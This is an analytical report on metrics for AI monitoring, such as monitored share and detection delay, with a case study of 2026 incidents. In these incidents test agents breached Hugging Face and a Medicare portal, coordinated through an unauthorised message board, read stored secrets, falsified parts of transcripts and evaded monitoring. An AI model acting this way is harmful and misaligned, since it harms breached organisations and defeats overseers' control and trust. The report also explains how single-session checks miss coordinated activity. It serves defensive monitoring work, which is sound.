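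Some operators may be unable to let people read live chats. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* suggests validating a classifier on artificial conversations and outside datasets instead, and applying it only to the model's responses. This protects users' messages, but it can't replace a random sample of live traffic. Artificial conversations contain the harms their designers thought of, so they are least useful for finding unexpected ones. Results from public data can also transfer poorly, as with the questions that worked on WildChat but then failed.

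Outsiders can verify very little of this. Researchers interviewed in Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* say companies publish only the usage data they want people to see. One of them, Anka Reuel of Stanford University, helps lead the AI Observatory, a public platform that independently analyses real AI conversations. Outsiders can use such a platform to find kinds of misuse that a company hasn't mentioned, but they can't measure the company's miss rate unless they know which conversations its checks flagged.

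Even inside a company, neither Clio nor random review can find failures in traffic missing from the sample. Some activity also runs without the usual live checks, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

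## Monitored share and detection delay in the agent incidents of 2026

Clio and random review can find harms only in activity that the operator records and samples. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI had monitors that read its agents' reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. It didn't find out that its agents were involved until a week after the attack ended.

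Five system metrics describe failures of this kind:

- **Monitored share:** the activity that at least one safety check examines, divided by all activity of the operator's models.
- **Detection delay:** the time from the start of an unsafe event to the operator's discovery of it.
- **Time to containment:** the time from discovery until the unsafe activity has stopped and can't resume.
- **Time to notification:** the time from discovery until the operator tells those affected.
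- **First to notice:** whether the operator, the affected organisation or someone else discovered the event first.

An operator can calculate the monitored share at any time, but it can calculate the other four metrics only for incidents that somebody has found. An operator with very poor monitoring might therefore have no delays to report.

### Low flag rates and unmonitored activity

Suppose an operator runs a million agent sessions a day and monitors 90% of them. The other 10% are internal tests with the safeguards turned off, where unsafe behaviour is a hundred times as common.

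| | Monitored | Unmonitored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Unsafe sessions | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| Unsafe sessions flagged | 81 | 0 | 81 |

Ignoring false positives, the flag rate is 0.009%. The true share of unsafe sessions is 0.109%, about 12 times as high. The check catches 90% of the unsafe sessions it examines but only about 7% of all unsafe sessions, because

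**system recall = recall in monitored activity × share of unsafe activity that is monitored**

The second factor is 90 / 1,090, or about 8%, even though the monitored share is 90%. The two would be equal only if unsafe behaviour were as common in monitored sessions as in unmonitored ones.

After the attack, OpenAI measured how often its agents compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test from which the attack arose. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the rate can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The July tests ran without these protections or the monitors.

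The monitored share also depends on the unit of measurement. If the only unmonitored sessions are 1% of the total but use half of an operator's computing power, the monitored share is 99% of sessions but 50% of computation. The share of computation would have been more informative in July, since OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to agents that used an extremely large amount of reasoning.

To count all activity, an operator needs records that exist whether or not a monitor is running, such as billing or computer allocation records. Any session that appears in these records but not in the monitor's log is unmonitored. Reviewers can read a random sample of the unmonitored sessions. If they find nothing unsafe in 3,000, the 95% upper bound on unsafe sessions is about 0.1% of the unmonitored sessions, or 0.01% of all sessions in the example. Without the sample, the operator can't rule out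 that all 100,000 unmonitored sessions are unsafe.

### The incidents by date

OpenAI's technical report contains most of the dates for the first case, the Hugging Face attack. In the second case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public data on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. In the third case, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests.

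| Date in 2026 | Case | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's tests | The earliest of the incidents |
| Late May | Hugging Face | An OpenAI team sees an agent use an unauthorised message board and sees disallowed internet access |
| June 18 | Medicare | An OpenAI agent accesses the portal |
| June 27 | Hugging Face | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym test, which they allow to continue |
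| July 5 | Hugging Face | A second alert leads OpenAI to open a security incident |
| July 11–13 | Hugging Face | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 19 | Hugging Face | A third alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| July 20 | Hugging Face | OpenAI links the attack to its agents and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | Hugging Face | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |
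| July 30 | Anthropic's tests | Anthropic discloses the incidents |
| By August 12 | Medicare | OpenAI's security team documents the access |
| September 10 | Medicare | OpenAI emails the responsible agency |

All three cases arose in testing, so an operator that monitored only its customers' traffic would have missed them. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI said the Australian breaches occurred while it was evaluating an unreleased model.

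### How long OpenAI took to detect the Hugging Face attack

The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on July 11, and OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, a detection delay of a little over eight days. The delay would be about 11 days if counted from July 8, when agents regained unintended internet access, and 54 days if counted from May 26, when agents first had such access. All three starting points are defensible, so an operator should state which event it counts from.

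Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signals that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. In late May, a team noticed unusual behaviour almost as soon as it began. On June 27, responders traced an alert to agents that were using a shared service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test. On July 5, OpenAI found that agents had compromised the service and took it offline. The leaders of that response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, and the tests resumed on July 7.

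An operator should therefore measure two delays: the time from the start of the event to the first signal, and the time from the first signal until someone understands it. At OpenAI, the second delay was about eight weeks. A faster monitor would not have shortened that delay much if staff had treated its alerts the same way.

Agents triggered the July 19 alert when they turned to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which was separate from their activity involving Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Without the July 19 activity, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its role in the Hugging Face incident.

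Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected it "earlier this week", so detection took at most about five days. The company's system found the attack by correlating several security signals. Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers but didn't yet know whose model was behind them.

### Containment after the alert

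OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC on July 19, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, from OpenAI's systems. OpenAI had blocked new runs of the test by July 20. It reported shutting down all work with the family of research models by July 23, then found another version of the model still in use and shut it down on July 29.

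The time to containment was between five and a half hours and ten days, depending on what counts as contained. The shortest figure is the time until the response began. The time until the last affected model stopped is more useful to an operator that wants to know how long the danger lasted, although that model had little traffic.

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it recognised the connection. OpenAI (2026) published its first account the next day.

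### The 84 days in the Medicare case

OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover the access of June 18, and then at least 29 more to tell the government, in an email on September 10. The first delay was a failure of monitoring, and the second was a failure to report what OpenAI already knew.

The two dates give a gap of 84 days, but they come from different time zones. In Australian time, the access took place early on June 19 and the email arrived at 2:42 am on September 10, so the gap was just under 83 days. Operators should record all times in one time zone, because a one-day error that hardly matters here would matter for a two-day deadline.

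The email also went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency, Services Australia, first looked at it almost 36 hours later. Information Age reports that the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. An operator can shorten this last delay by agreeing in advance on a contact who will respond.

Late notification can prolong the risk even after an agent has stopped. OpenAI's agent had found a weakness in the Medicare portal, and Services Australia confirmed it only on September 15. Anyone else who found the weakness before then could have used it. The known harm was small. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister calls the impact "relatively minor", and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

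OpenAI discovered the Medicare access in a review of old runs that it began after the Hugging Face attack. Such reviews make average detection delays hard to interpret, because an operator can lower its average by no longer checking old records. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry in October that it was checking tests back to November 2025. If it found an incident from that month, the detection delay would be about 11 months, which would raise OpenAI's average.

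The average detection delay for recent incidents is too low at first, because the incidents that take longer to detect have not been found yet. Any incident already found from last month, for example, has a delay of a few weeks at most. Operators should group incidents by the month in which they occurred and update the figures for earlier months as they find more.

For Anthropic's tests, the dates give only the time from incident to public disclosure. The earliest incident was in April, between 91 and 120 days before the July 30 disclosure. Anthropic may have discovered it and told those affected well before then, so this range isn't a detection delay.

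### Why checks on single sessions can miss joint activity

Working at OpenAI's offices, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the Hugging Face attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work separately, but about 1,200 of them shared a message board between July 8 and July 13. Those agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

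When agents divide up an attack, each session may contain only a small part of it, so checking sessions one at a time can miss the attack, just as checking single requests can miss escalation. An operator can link one person's sessions through their account, but the agents in July were working on different tasks and had no such obvious link.

Many of the sessions in July were plainly unsafe on their own. OpenAI later ran its automatic reviewer on some of them and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each, so checks on single sessions would probably have detected this incident. But those checks could have produced hundreds of separate flags for cheating on a test, and staff might not have realised that the agents were working together.

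Reading transcripts at random would also have helped. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, then 4% of them used the message board, and a reviewer who read 100 random transcripts would have had a 98% chance of seeing at least one that did. A group of only ten agents would probably be hard to find this way.

### Measures across sessions

Several measures can reveal joint activity that individual sessions don't show. The middle column assumes that the agents are meant to work separately.

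| Measure | Normal result | In the July incident |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the largest group of sessions linked by shared messages or files | 1 | About 1,200 |
| Sessions that act against the same outside organisation | 0 | About 700 |
| Share of the affected tasks that no model has ever solved | About the same as their share of all tasks (22%) | 93% |

An operator measures the largest group by linking two sessions whenever one reads something the other wrote. Separate agents should have no such links, so the alarm can be set at a very small number of linked sessions. Wijk and colleagues report that more than 50 agents had found the message board within a few hours of the first message on July 8. If OpenAI had logged which sessions wrote and read each message, an alarm set at ten linked sessions would have gone off more than two days before the agents first obtained data from Hugging Face.

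Some links are harmless. Thousands of sessions may download the same software package, and OpenAI allows some agents to work in teams. To avoid constant false alarms, the operator should exclude files it supplied itself and links within an approved team.

Unusual text that appears in many sessions can reveal a link between them when there is no record of who read what. Suppose a string normally appears in 1 session in 100,000. Among 30,000 sessions, it would appear in 0.3 on average, and the probability of it appearing in five or more by chance is about 1 in 63,000. But an operator that tracked a million such strings would get about 16 false alarms, so it should treat a match as a reason to examine the sessions.

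The last row of the table is based on the tasks themselves. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. An operator that compared flag rates by task would see this concentration. It could then monitor sessions on apparently impossible tasks more closely, or remove those tasks.

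Counting who gives instructions to whom can help with containment. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the message board during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to that agent (30%, with a 95% interval of 17% to 48%). Stopping such an agent first might disrupt the group. Activity against Hugging Face fell after the main coordinators' runs ended, but many other runs ended at about the same time and the attack had produced little of use to the agents, which might also explain the fall.

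The operator should take these counts from the shared services and the network as well as from the agents' transcripts, because a second, independent record lets it check whether agents have altered the transcripts or logs. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see.

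### What OpenAI monitors since the attack

Before the attack, OpenAI monitored "many" of its main training runs and a "significant majority" of its staff's use of coding agents. In August, it began to require monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and evaluation with tools. The requirement applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. For the more capable Astra class, it covers every use with tools.

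OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes four automated layers, from probes that read the model's activations to an automated investigation. People then respond to the most serious cases. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system now covers all frontier training runs that use reinforcement learning, all frontier evaluations and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

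These statements describe which categories OpenAI monitors but don't give a measured share of all activity. A rule that covers a whole category can also have gaps in practice. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that, in internal use, OpenAI found a gap in how it enforced monitoring on work that its own agents launched. The monitored share can therefore fall without the operator deciding to lower it, and the operator won't notice if it assumes full coverage because its policy requires it.

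OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the records of the July attack. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay probably overstates the system's performance, because OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like and had used that knowledge to improve its monitors for the investigation. It also can't show how people would have responded to the alert, and in June they let the test continue.

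A real incident in September is better evidence, although it is only one case. A model reached the live internet during training, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going.

OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If OpenAI meets both targets, at most about an hour should pass between the monitor flagging severe activity and staff pausing it, compared with five and a half hours on July 19. That hour excludes the time the monitor takes to find the activity. OpenAI should publish how often it meets each target, along with the average and longest delays.

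### Deadlines in the EU's code of practice

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. It sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and the deadline for a first report depends on the harm.

| Serious incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
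| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. For the Hugging Face attack, that was July 20, so a five-day deadline would have ended on July 25. OpenAI had told Hugging Face and the public by July 21. OpenAI was aware of the Medicare access by August 12, so the same deadline would have ended by August 17. The email to Services Australia came at least 24 days after that deadline and would have missed even a 15-day deadline by at least two weeks.

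These comparisons only give a sense of scale, because the code requires reports to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. A developer could meet the deadline without telling the breached organisation. The code would probably not have applied to the Medicare case, because it covers the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market and the Medicare agent used an unreleased model. The breach also had so little impact that it might not count as serious. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was for internal research only, so the code may not cover it either. It is more likely to cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, because OpenAI sells that model.

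The deadlines also don't penalise slow detection. A developer that takes 55 days to discover an incident and four more to report it meets a five-day deadline, while one that discovers it within an hour but takes six days to report it misses the deadline. Counting from the incident would give developers a stronger incentive to monitor, but they can't report incidents they haven't discovered. Regulators could instead require developers to state the detection delay in every report and to publish their monitored share.

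Australia has no equivalent deadline, but its government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. At the October inquiry, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, supported mandatory reporting of breaches and said the company would now notify affected parties immediately. He said it was "better to inform, even with partial information". Early reports will sometimes be wrong, so a workable rule would need a short deadline for a first notice and a later one for the full account.
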